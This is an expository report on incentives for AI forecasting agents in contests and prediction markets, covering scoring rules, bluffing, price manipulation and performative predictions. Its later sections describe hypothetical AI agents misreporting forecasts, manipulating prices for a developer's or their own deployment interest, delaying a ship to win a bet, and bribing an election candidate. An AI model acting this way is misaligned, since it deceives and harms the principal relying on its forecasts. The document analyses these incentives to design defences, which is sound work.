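Nobody appears to have documented an AI entry in these contests deliberately submitting a probability it didn't believe. The nearest case is the "porcupine distribution" that Metaculus describes in its spring report. Some questions asked for a whole number, such as a count of Airbus deliveries, but accepted forecasts over a continuous range. Some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without showing greater skill. This exploited the question format, but it wasn't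 a false report, since Airbus can't deliver a fraction of an aircraft. Metaculus converts such questions to a different type when it finds them.

Many bot makers change a model's probability before submitting it. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' research, found that 38% of prize winners in autumn 2025 capped extreme forecasts, and that those who did tended to score higher. The review suggests that caps protect against a misread question or an outdated news story, which can erase a bot's gains for the season if it is nearly certain of the wrong answer. Capping therefore seems to correct for unreliable beliefs, and it moves reports in the opposite direction from extremising.

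The evidence of copying on ForecastBench is also ambiguous. One leading anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. But half of the market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree that closely. Dominus warns that a forecast's closeness to the market price doesn't show how the entrant produced it.

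In some entries, the model doesn't have the information it would need to plan a gamble. Metaculus' own bots use a prompt that tells the model it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, and for yes-or-no questions the prompt doesn't mention the scoring rule, the prize or any rivals. A gamble by such a bot would have to come from the code around the model. Nobody could tell from the outcomes alone whether a bot had gambled or was overconfident, but Metaculus requires bot makers to be willing to share their code or describe how their bots work. Metaculus could use this requirement to compare the forecast a winning bot's model produced with the one the bot submitted.

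## Prediction markets with AI traders

In a prediction market, traders publicly state probabilities one after another by moving a price, and each is rewarded for improving on the previous trader's price. The shipping company could let its four candidates trade on each possible port closure and use the final price as its forecast. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule is the version closest to a scoring rule. It is an automated market maker that pays each trader the change in score that results from their moving the price.

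### A chain of relative scores

The market maker opens with a price, such as 0.5, that serves as a public probability. Any trader may replace it. Once the outcome is known, a trader who moved the price from r to r′ receives

S(r′, x) − S(r, x)

The trader's report is the new price, which is scored relative to the previous price, r. The trader can't change r, so in a single trade it does best to move the price to its belief. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls this a truthful trade, based on a belief that includes whatever the trader has learned from earlier prices.

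The most common version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, uses the logarithmic score multiplied by a constant b. Here are two trades with b = 100:

| Trade | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First trader, 0.5 to 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
| Second trader, 0.8 to 0.6 | −28.8 | +69.3 |
| Both together | +18.2 | −22.3 |

The total is what a single trader would have made by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.6, because the intermediate scores cancel. The market maker therefore pays only for the difference between the first price and the last. If it starts with n equally likely outcomes, it can lose at most b ln n, however many trades take place. For a yes-or-no event with b = 100, that is 69.3, so the company could lose at most about 13,900 on its 200 questions.

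Relative scores in a contest add up to zero, but a principal who subsidizes a prediction market expects to lose money. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) explains that without a subsidy, rational traders who start from the same beliefs won't trade at all. Any offer to trade suggests that the trader making it knows something the others don't, so nobody accepts.

### Buying shares

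Traders usually buy shares instead of naming probabilities. A "yes" share pays 1 if the event happens, and a "no" share pays 1 if it doesn't. If traders have bought y yes shares and z no shares, the market maker calculates

C(y, z) = b ln(exp(y/b) + exp(z/b))

and charges each buyer the increase in C. The price of a yes share is

exp(y/b) / (exp(y/b) + exp(z/b))

To move the price from 0.5 to 0.8 with b = 100, a trader buys 138.6 yes shares for 91.6. If the event happens, the shares pay 138.6, a profit of 47.0. If it doesn't, the trader loses the 91.6. A trader who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to make 19.3. Stopping at 0.7 would lower the expected profit to 16.7, and continuing to 0.9 would lower it to 14.8.

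The expected profit from an honest trade is b times the relative entropy (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the trader's belief and the old price. This profit shrinks quickly as the price approaches that belief. A trader who believes 0.82 and finds the price at 0.8 expects to make only 0.13. An AI agent has no reason to look for such a correction if the research costs more than that. The principal can raise b to pay more for small improvements, but its maximum loss rises in proportion.

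Moving the price all the way to its belief is optimal for a trader that trades only once, wants the highest expected profit, can afford the trade, and has no stake outside the market. A trader that believes the probability is 0.8 but has only 50 to spend can't push the price past 0.70. A trader with the same belief that owns 100 and maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, a common model of caution, stops at about 0.66. If the company deploys only the most profitable trader, the traders are competing for a single prize, which gives them reason to gamble.

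### Bluffing and delay

A trader who can trade again later may gain by misleading the others first. Suppose Alice and Bob each privately see one fair coin, and the event is that both coins landed heads. The market opens at the correct probability, 0.25, with b = 100. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

If Alice sees tails, she knows the event didn't happen. An honest trade moves the price to 0 and earns her 28.8. She can instead pretend to have seen heads by moving the price to 0.5, which costs her 40.5. If Bob has heads and believes her, he moves the price to 1. Alice can then move it to 0 for an unlimited profit, so it can't be an equilibrium for Alice to be honest and Bob to trust her.

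Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium for a version in which Alice's first trade must either be honest or pretend that she has heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. Bob allows for this, so when he has heads he moves the price only to 0.75. A bluff then costs Alice 40.5 and earns her 138.6 half the time, for an average profit of 28.8, the same as honesty. Her last trade is honest because she has no later trade to profit from, so the final price is right. But if a principal reads the price after Alice's first trade, in one market out of six it will be 0.5 even though Alice already knows that the event didn't happen.

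Bluffing is profitable here because the two signals are complements, worth more together than separately. Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are independent of one another and jointly affect the outcome, as votes do in an election, honest trading is not an equilibrium as long as every signal matters and someone trades more than once. If trading can go on indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades.

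The result reverses when the signals are separate, noisy readings of the same fact. In the paper's example, traders bet on whether a manufacturer used poor materials in a batch of products, and each trader knows only whether its own unit broke. Once the quality of the materials is known, whether one unit broke doesn't help predict whether another did. The only equilibrium is then for traders to trade honestly and immediately, as long as different signals lead to different beliefs. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that such signals are substitutes, so a trader gains more by using its own signal first than by waiting to combine it with the others.

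Neither of Chen and colleagues' theorems covers agents with shared errors. If two port forecasters misread the same shipping notice, their signals are related even after the outcome is fixed, so they are neither independent nor conditionally independent.

To reduce bluffing, they propose multiplying profits and losses by a factor that falls as trading continues. When two traders have independent signals, the price then approaches the probability based on both signals exponentially fast in every equilibrium. In the coin example, halving the value of Alice's second trade would cut her bluffing rate from a third to a fifteenth. The disadvantage is that traders also earn less for trading on genuine news that arrives late.

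### Events that a market can and can't aggregate

Honest traders sometimes fail to combine their information. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins, and the market is on whether exactly one landed heads. After seeing one coin, each still thinks the probability is 0.5, so if the price opens at 0.5, neither has a reason to move it. The price stays there even though the two of them together know the answer. A principal could add a market on Alice's coin, which would pay her to reveal what she saw.

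*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies the contracts, or "securities", that avoid this problem and calls them separable. A security is non-separable if, for some starting beliefs and some price, every trader's expected value equals the price whatever its signal, although the true value may differ from the price. Otherwise it is separable. At any uninformative price for a separable security, at least one trader may have a signal that makes trading profitable.

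Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable security approaches the value implied by the traders' pooled information in every equilibrium, even if traders bluff. For a non-separable security, this fails in at least one equilibrium under some starting beliefs. Separable securities include those that pay in exactly one state of the world, such as "both coins landed heads", and those whose value rises with a weighted sum of the traders' signals. Bluffing in the two-heads market can therefore delay the right price but can't prevent it, given enough rounds.

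The theorem assumes rational traders with precise beliefs. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that trading in a separable security can fail to aggregate information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike acting on them. The market maker's opening price can then affect the result, and their experiment with human traders confirmed both effects. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable. They propose letting traders acquire further signals.

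### Honest trades and accurate prices

Comparing final prices with outcomes doesn't show whether AI agents trade on their beliefs. A final price can be accurate even if a trader bluffed, as in the two-heads market, or useless even if everyone was honest, as in the one-head market. To test whether agents trade on their beliefs, a researcher would have to record each agent's probability just before it trades and compare that with the price just after, allowing for the agent's budget and attitude to risk.

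The largest experiment so far mainly tests accuracy. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran markets with three language models trading in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. The market maker used the logarithmic rule with b = 100, and each trader had £1,000. The models traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a threshold. Three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country would pass a million, together determined the answer. Every trader knew how the signals determined it and who saw which signal.

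Galanis used four versions of the market, all with separable securities, so the theory predicts an accurate final price in each. He ran 3,500 markets in January 2026 with eight smaller or older models, and 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

| Version | When the answer is yes | Actual signals | Each trader sees | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
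|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | All yes | One signal | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | One signal | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes | All yes | One signal | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | All yes | Two signals | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The perfect score in the medium version is less impressive than it looks, because the last trader doesn't need to learn anything from the price. The third trader always trades last, and in that version it holds the "no" signal, which settles the answer.

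The very hard version requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. Each trader sees the other two traders' signals but not its own:

1. Trader 1 sees two yeses. The answer is yes if the missing signal is no, and no if it is yes, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two noes, it would have set the price at 0. Everyone now knows that signals 2 and 3 aren't both no.
2. Trader 2 also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If signal 3 had been no, trader 2 could have worked out that signal 2 was yes, and would have moved the price to 0 or 1.
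3. Trader 3 can infer from this that signal 3 is yes. All three signals are therefore yes, the answer is no, and the price should fall to 0.

Two thirds of the April markets in this version ended near 0.5. The stronger models were confidently wrong less often than the full January group (10.4% of markets against 30.3%), but they were not right more often. A trader that misses the inference and believes the probability is 0.5 will leave the price there, so this failure isn't evidence of dishonesty. Galanis compares it with experiments on people, who rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since April, so today's agents may do better.

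In January, the average trader lost £46, but would have earned £25 if the final prices had been fully accurate. In this kind of market, the traders' combined profit is b times the improvement in the logarithmic score, so a combined loss means the final prices scored worse on average than the opening ones. A minority of disastrous markets caused the loss. The typical market did well in the easy and medium versions, and a more capable team mainly reduced the number of disasters. An agent earned more if it scored higher on a general index of model capability, and less if its team's average score was higher.

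In half the markets, the agents could post public comments, which give some evidence about bluffing. Another language model classified each comment as revealing, withholding or lying about the agent's signal. Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the rounds in which a market could end, even when they knew that the market would last nine rounds. In nine-round markets, the first two traders didn't reveal noticeably more at their own last trades, although they had nothing to lose by being honest then.

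This suggests that the agents concealed information without the planning ahead that a profitable bluff requires. Instructing them to maximise profit over all rounds instead of only the current one had no detectable effect on the honesty of their messages or the accuracy of the price. But these results don't show whether the agents' trades matched their beliefs, because an agent can withhold a signal from its comments and still trade on it.

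### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when copies of one model trade with each other. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, traded on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The market used the logarithmic rule with b = 100, and each agent started with $100.

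The agents' errors had an average correlation of 0.70. If N forecasters have equally variable errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them reduces the variance as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents and a correlation of 0.70, the formula gives about 1.4. Adding agents hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. In the experiment, markets with 5 to 40 agents were right 66.0% to 69.6% of the time, while one agent answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. These differences are within the margin of error, so the market had no clear effect on accuracy. The formula is only approximate here, because it describes a simple average, while a market gives richer traders more weight.

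Mixing models from different developers reduced the correlation to about 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, but it also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so a principal wouldn't necessarily want the less correlated version.

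This experiment can't show whether agents trade on their beliefs, because the models didn't choose their trades. Each model stated an answer and a confidence, and a fixed rule determined the trade. If the confidence exceeded the price, the agent spent a share of its wealth equal to the difference. An agent with $100 and a confidence of 0.8 would spend $30 when the price was 0.5, which would raise the price to 0.63. An unconstrained trader with the same belief would spend $91.60 and raise it to 0.8. If the confidence was below the price, the agent didn't trade, so the price didn't reflect its lower estimate.

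A market rewards an agent for correcting a shared error, whereas WOMAC can penalise the correction. Suppose three copies of one model leave the price at 0.5 when the true probability is 0.3. A fourth agent that moves it to 0.3 expects to make 8.2 with b = 100. But if the copies trade last and learn nothing from the fourth agent's trade, they will push the price back to 0.5. They lose 8.2 on average, but the principal still gets the wrong forecast.

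### When winnings carry over

If agents keep their winnings from one question to the next, successful agents gain more influence over later prices. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, studied this with copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and published the study's predictions and pass marks in advance. The agents bet in a parimutuel pool, with no market maker or subsidy. All stakes go into one pot, and those who backed the actual outcome share it in proportion to their bets.

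Suppose each agent divides its whole wealth among the outcomes in proportion to its beliefs. In each round, its wealth is multiplied by the share it bet on the actual outcome, divided by the share of the whole pool bet on that outcome. The pool's share is the same for every agent, so the gap between two agents' growth rates equals the gap between their average logarithmic scores. The better-informed agent should therefore gain wealth relative to the other at a predictable rate.

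Qian first showed agents partial or noisy information about three coin flips and asked for their probabilities. The differences in growth matched the differences in information implied by the agents' answers to within 0.046 nats, the unit of the logarithmic score. He calculated growth by assuming that the agents bet exactly the probabilities they had stated, so the result shows that those probabilities were well calibrated but doesn't show whether the agents would bet on them.

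In a second test, the agents placed their own bets for 40 rounds. Three agents saw the same coin flip, one perfectly and the other two through sensors that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. In all five runs, the agent with the perfect view ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth. Honest proportional betting would produce the same result, because the agent with the 10% error rate would fall behind by a factor of e^0.325 per round and have about two millionths of the leader's wealth after 40 rounds.

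A market with two identically informed agents gave more direct evidence about how the agents bet. Two agents saw the first of three coin flips, and a third agent saw the second. The first two should have ended with equal wealth, but did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. The agents often staked everything on one outcome, so a single difference between the pair's bets could leave one of them with nothing for the rest of the run. The fifth run could not be scored because no agent had bet on the actual outcome. Each agent had seen only one coin and should have given that outcome a probability of one quarter, so none of the three bet in proportion to its belief in that round. An agent that wants the most money on average and isn't worried about ruin may have good reason to bet this way.

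Concentrated wealth makes the odds more accurate when one agent knows everything the others know, as in the test with the three sensors. It does harm when poorer agents have information that the richest one lacks, because the odds then come to reflect a single agent's bets. The shipping company could avoid this by giving each candidate a fresh budget for every port closure and adding up their profits separately.

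## Manipulation of market prices and of the events forecast

The traders described so far want only trading profits and cannot influence the events they bet on. A trader with other goals may engage in price manipulation, accepting a loss to mislead whoever reads the price. If a trader can influence the event, it can also engage in outcome manipulation, which means changing the event so that its bet pays.

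In 2003, some critics of the Policy Analysis Market, a planned US government market on geopolitical events, feared that terrorists would trade on it to distract attention from their real targets. Others feared that a market on attacks would reward people for carrying them out (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*). The Pentagon cancelled the project, although the market wouldn't have allowed bets on where or when an attack would happen.

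Price manipulation makes the forecast wrong. When a trader manipulates the outcome instead, the forecast may be exactly right, but the trader's actions leave the principal worse off.

### What a false price costs the trader

Suppose a trader believes an event has a probability of p and gains k for every percentage point by which it raises the final price. It trades last, in a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule. Raising the price from p to r loses it, on average, b times the relative entropy between p and r. One more small step up costs b(r − p) / (r(1 − r)) per unit of price and brings in 100k, so the trader stops where the two are equal:

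r − p = (100k / b) × r(1 − r)

The left side is the distortion. It is never zero unless k is, so even a slight outside interest moves the price a little. The price at which the trader starts doesn't matter. Here are the results for a belief of 0.5 and a gain of 1 per point:

| b | Final price | Manipulator's expected loss | Most the market maker can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.707 | 9.4 | 69 |
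| 500 | 0.550 | 2.5 | 347 |
| 1,000 | 0.525 | 1.2 | 693 |

When b is large, doubling it roughly halves the distortion but also doubles the principal's maximum loss. Raising b also weakens the incentive to correct the remaining distortion. For another trader with the same belief as the manipulator, the expected profit from moving the price back equals the manipulator's expected loss, which shrinks as b grows.

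The damage from manipulation comes mostly from not knowing what the manipulator wants, because a reader who knows k can undo the distortion. With b at 100 and k at 1, a final price of 0.707 implies a belief of 0.5. But if the trader is equally likely to want to lower the price, with k at −1, the same price could also come from a belief of 0.914.

### The argument that manipulators improve accuracy

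That uncertainty is central to Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, which argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate on average. The paper adds a manipulator to a model of trading developed by the economist Albert Kyle. The manipulator has a target price and dislikes any departure from it, by an amount that grows with the square of the gap. The argument runs as follows:

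1. Other traders don't know the target, but they know its average. They allow for the average push, so it has no effect on the price.
2. What remains is the unpredictable part of the push. It is unrelated to the truth, like the trades of someone betting at random.
3. Informed traders profit at the expense of such trades, so they expect to earn more when the manipulator's target is more uncertain.
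4. Higher profits lead more traders to pay for research.
5. The extra research improves the price by more than the manipulator's trades harm it.

The basic version of Kyle's model shows how the last step can hold. A single informed trader trades just enough for the price to remove half the initial uncertainty about the asset's value, measured as variance. If the random trades double in size, the informed trader doubles its own trades, so the price stays as accurate as before and the trader's profit doubles.

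Suppose traders can choose whether to do the research, which costs 45. Before that cost, one informed trader would earn 50, while two would earn about 24 each, so only one does the research. If a manipulator doubles the random trading, two informed traders would earn about 47 each, so a second one joins. The price then leaves only a third of the initial uncertainty instead of half.

Each premise can fail. Traders may be unable to find the information, or finding it may cost more than the extra profit. They may also lack the money or the tolerance for risk to bet against the manipulator. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are indifferent to risk. And traders won't have time to respond if the manipulator trades just before the principal reads the price.

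Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* accepts that a manipulator's trade can move the price once everyone else's behaviour is fixed. Its claim about manipulators concerns the average over everything the manipulator might have wanted and everything traders might have known. A commenter asked how an informed insider could ever move a price that a manipulator couldn't. The reply was that traders can't tell the two apart after the fact. A principal who makes one large decision from one price may find little reassurance in an average over many possible manipulators.

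The laboratory evidence is mixed. In an experiment that Hanson, Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders had an incentive to distort the price. They failed to make it less accurate, because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to accept offers. But Deck, Lin and Porter found in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011) that determined, well-funded manipulators could destroy a market's ability to combine information and mislead people who based forecasts on its prices. Porter worked on both experiments, so the manipulators' funding is a more plausible explanation for the different results than a difference in outlook between the research teams.

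### Random pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long a false price lasts by placing bets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. Users of the platform traded in a currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. In the first they bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points, in the second they lowered it by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing.

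The gap between the raised and lowered groups began at about 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. More than half of the effect of one uninformed bet remained after two months. Automated traders looking for mispriced markets already did much of the trading on Manifold, but they didn't remove the effect.

Some markets resisted better than others. The table shows how much of the gap had disappeared after a week.

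| Feature of the market | Markets with more of it | Markets with less of it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, and the researchers didn't assign these features at random. But all five differences are in the direction their model predicts. In that model, traders who treat the price as evidence shift their beliefs towards it, so they have less reason to push it back to its earlier level. An independent forecast on Metaculus gives them something else to rely on. If traders believed the price completely, it would never return to that level.

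Even traders who ignore the price may not fully reverse a manipulation of it. In the researchers' simulations, 11 cautious traders with widely differing beliefs reversed only about 40% of a 5-point push, because none of them had enough money or appetite for risk to do more. The reversal was larger when there were more traders or their beliefs were more alike.

The small stakes probably explain much of the persistence. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. Under Manifold's pricing formula, a trader who corrected a $2 push at a price near 0.5 could expect to gain about ten cents for charity, which is too little for most people to investigate a question.

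A follow-up in 110 markets used a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The researchers pushed each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster, but the raised group stayed above the lowered group on all six days with full data. Correcting a typical push would still have earned only about 60 cents, so the follow-up provides little evidence about markets where traders have large sums at stake.

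None of this refutes Hanson and Oprea. Manifold's traders had no reason to expect a manipulator, and so no reason to do extra research. The experiment measured how long prices stayed displaced, not whether markets are more accurate when traders expect manipulators. The experiment does count against the assumption that someone will quickly notice and correct an uninformed bet. A principal running small markets, such as the shipping company with its markets on port closures, should expect many such bets to go uncorrected.

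### A trader with much of the market's money

A manipulator who can spend millions is a different case. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with 100 ordinary traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the rest. In each period, every ordinary trader receives a noisy signal of the true value, updates its valuation and places an order, while the whale's valuation stays fixed.

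An approximate formula summarises the result. If each trader's order is proportional to its budget times the gap between its valuation and the price, the orders balance when the price equals the average valuation, weighted by budget. If the ordinary traders are right on average, then

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's valuation error

In the main simulations, the whale valued the contract 0.1 too high and needed about 40% of all the money to cause an error that the researchers considered meaningful, which is 0.04 by the formula. But a whale that acted as if the value were 0.4 too high could cause the same error with 10% of the money. Someone trying to mislead voters would presumably choose an extreme valuation, so the 40% figure overstates how safe markets are.

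The formula's other assumptions could make it understate or overstate the error in the price. It assumes that the ordinary traders' signals are independent and centred on the truth, so their errors cancel and only the whale's remains. Copies of one AI model wouldn't satisfy this, and any error they shared would carry into the price. The formula also holds the whale's share of the money fixed, whereas a whale that keeps betting on a false value should lose money to better-informed traders. Finally, it assumes that the whale doesn't plan ahead or time its bets.

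The simulations also varied how strongly ordinary traders copied the price. Small and moderate amounts of copying hardly slowed the recovery from a distortion. When traders relied on the price alone, the recovery was slower and the price oscillated. Traders who were slow to revise their valuations also prolonged the distortion.

Smart and colleagues suggest limiting the size of trades or budgets. Older platforms did this. PredictIt, for example, capped each trader at a few thousand dollars per market, while some newer platforms accept positions in the millions. The shipping company can set its candidates' budgets, but this helps only to a limited extent because there are only four candidates. With equal budgets, each holds a quarter of the money, so a candidate that acted as if a closure were 0.4 more likely than it is would move the price by about 0.1.

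A large bet can move a market price without being manipulation. Smart and colleagues cite a French trader who staked $45 million on Donald Trump's victory in 2024 through Polymarket, temporarily raising Trump's odds. Trump won, but no one can tell from the price alone whether the trader was biased, lucky or well informed.

### Bets that a trader can make come true

A trader with inside information normally moves the price towards the truth, which helps a principal who wants only an accurate forecast. The other traders lose money and may then stop taking part. The problem is worse when the insider also controls the event. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a US think tank, says that opportunities for insider trading are angering lawmakers, and points to markets on whether a politician will use a particular word in a speech. The speaker can decide the outcome of such a market. People had bet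 on which words would be said during an October 2025 earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out words they had bet on.

The shipping company could face a more expensive version of this. Suppose it runs a market with b = 100 on whether a ship will leave late, and one of the traders is an AI agent that also schedules the loading. The price is 0.1, which is the right probability if the agent does its job. The agent could move the price almost to 1 and then delay the ship, for a profit of nearly 100 × ln 10, or 230. Its report would be honest, because once it had decided to delay the ship, it would believe that the ship would leave late. A proper scoring rule gives the agent a reason to report its belief about the event honestly, but doesn't discourage it from influencing the event.

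*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls a mechanism principal-aligned if it doesn't reward agents for harming the principal, and works out which proper scoring rules have this property. The quadratic score can reward such harm. Under it, an honest agent expects a score of 1 − p(1 − p), where p is now the probability that the ship leaves on time. This is lowest when p is 0.5 and highest when p is 0 or 1, so the agent gains from making the event more certain in either direction. If p starts at 0.9, the agent expects 0.91, and it can raise this to 1 by making sure the ship is late.

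Now add a bonus of 1 whenever the ship leaves on time. The agent's report can't affect the bonus, so honesty remains its best policy, by the lemma behind the relative score. But its expected payment becomes

1 − p(1 − p) + p = 1 + p²

which always rises with p. Delaying the ship would now lower the payment from 1.81 to 1. Any bonus smaller than 1 would leave some starting probabilities at which the agent gained from a delay.

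The bonus gets expensive when there are many agents. Shi and colleagues prove that with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that isn't. In the ship market, to remove the temptation of a 230 profit, the company has to promise an agent about 256 if the ship leaves on time, since the agent expects to receive that 90% of the time. If any of four agents could cause a delay, the company must promise all four the same amount, about 1,020 in total. Without those promises, the market maker could lose at most 230 to traders betting on a delay, however many there are.

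The paper extends these results to agents that can take only certain actions and to a principal whose interests are uncertain. In practice, a principal will often find it easier to exclude anyone who controls an event from the market on it. This loses information, because the agent that schedules the loading probably knows more than anyone else about whether the ship will be late.

### An adviser with a stake in the decision

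An AI adviser's outside interest may be much larger than anything it could win by trading. Suppose the company will buy a storm-routing service if the market gives a port closure a probability of at least 0.5, and the adviser's developer would make 10,000 from selling it. The adviser believes the probability is 0.3. With b at 100, it expects to lose 8.2 by moving the price from 0.3 to 0.5.

Raising b can't realistically solve this. To make the expected cost exceed 10,000, the company would need a b of more than 121,000, which would expose it to losses of about 84,000 if the market opened at 0.5. The company would do better to let other traders respond before it reads the price, and to avoid a sharp threshold that a small price change can cross. If it knows about the developer's interest, it can also discount or exclude the adviser's trades. Rivals may correct the price, as Hanson and Oprea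 argue, but in this market a correction would earn them only 8.2 on average, while the adviser has up to 10,000 to spend on pushing the price back up.

An adviser that wants to be deployed may also have a reason to change outcomes. Suppose deployment is worth 10,000 to the agent that schedules the loading, and that it alone predicted a late departure, so a delay would raise its chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points. The delay is then worth 500 to the agent, on top of the 230 from trading. The promised bonus of 256 is no longer enough to deter it, and the company would have to offer about 811. The right bonus therefore depends on everything the agent would gain from the delay, including rewards from outside the market that the company may not know about.

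Relative scores create the same temptation, since an agent gains when the outcome matches its prediction and not its rivals'. A commenter on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* gives the example of an AI predictor that bribes the favourite in an election to drop out and then bets on the other candidate. The reply was that a purely predictive model can, by default, only make predictions. That is a good reason to give forecasting agents read-only tools, so they can't send messages, place orders or change schedules. Read-only tools aren't a complete defence when the company acts on the forecasts, because a forecast can then change the outcome.

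## Competing advisers whose forecasts determine the decision

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the event it describes because someone acts on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for such a patient can be right, because a forecast above 70% leads the hospital to provide the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%.

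An adviser that wants the best expected score will report exactly 70%, which is too low to trigger the care and so leaves the patient with the higher risk of dying. Under the quadratic score, the adviser expects 0.87 from this report and less than 0.59 from one high enough to trigger the care.

### Honest forecasts that change the outcome

In other cases an honest forecast does exist. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast honest, or a fixed point, if it matches what the adviser believes after making it. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The adviser expects a quadratic score of 0.91 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.76 at 0.6, so the score gives it no reason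 to choose 0.1, which makes a run unlikely, over 0.9.

The best-scoring report usually isn't a fixed point anyway. Suppose the honest forecast of a port closure is 0.7, and every 10 points added to the forecast make a closure 3 points more likely. An adviser that reports 0.7 expects a quadratic score of 0.790. If it reports 0.85, the true probability rises to 0.745 and its expected score rises to 0.799. It accepts an error of about 0.1 because the outcome has become easier to predict. If the true probability changes by α for each unit of change in the report, and α is below 0.5, the best report satisfies

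report − resulting probability = α × (report − 0.5)

unless this would take it below 0 or above 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when there is only one fixed point. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never an honest probability strictly between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no events, the principal can make the error arbitrarily small by designing a suitable rule, if it knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But it may have to pay millions for accuracy near 2/3 and cents for accuracy near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring report under the quadratic score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true distribution.

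Competition between traders in a prediction market helps. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the market's equilibrium price is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight, since no trader can then do much to change the outcome.

### Forecasts for each possible action

The hospital could avoid the circularity by asking for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action it might take. The adviser can then honestly report a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a principal who knows only which variables influence which needs this condition to be sure that a correct forecast exists.

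The principal then uses a decision rule to choose an action based on the reports. The simplest is the max rule, which takes the action with the best forecast. This rule gives the adviser a new reason to lie. If it reports that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds the care. The adviser's forecast of 90% without care is correct, and its expected quadratic score is 0.91, compared with 0.84 if it had honestly forecast a 20% risk with extra care.

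Othman and Sandholm described this problem in a 2010 paper on decision markets. To apply their numbers to the shipping company, suppose an urgent cargo would arrive on time with probability 0.5 by the northern route and 0.25 by the southern one. The company takes the route with the higher reported probability and scores its adviser's forecast for that route with the logarithmic rule.

| Report for north | Report for south | Route taken | Expected score |
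|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | North | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | South | −0.562 |

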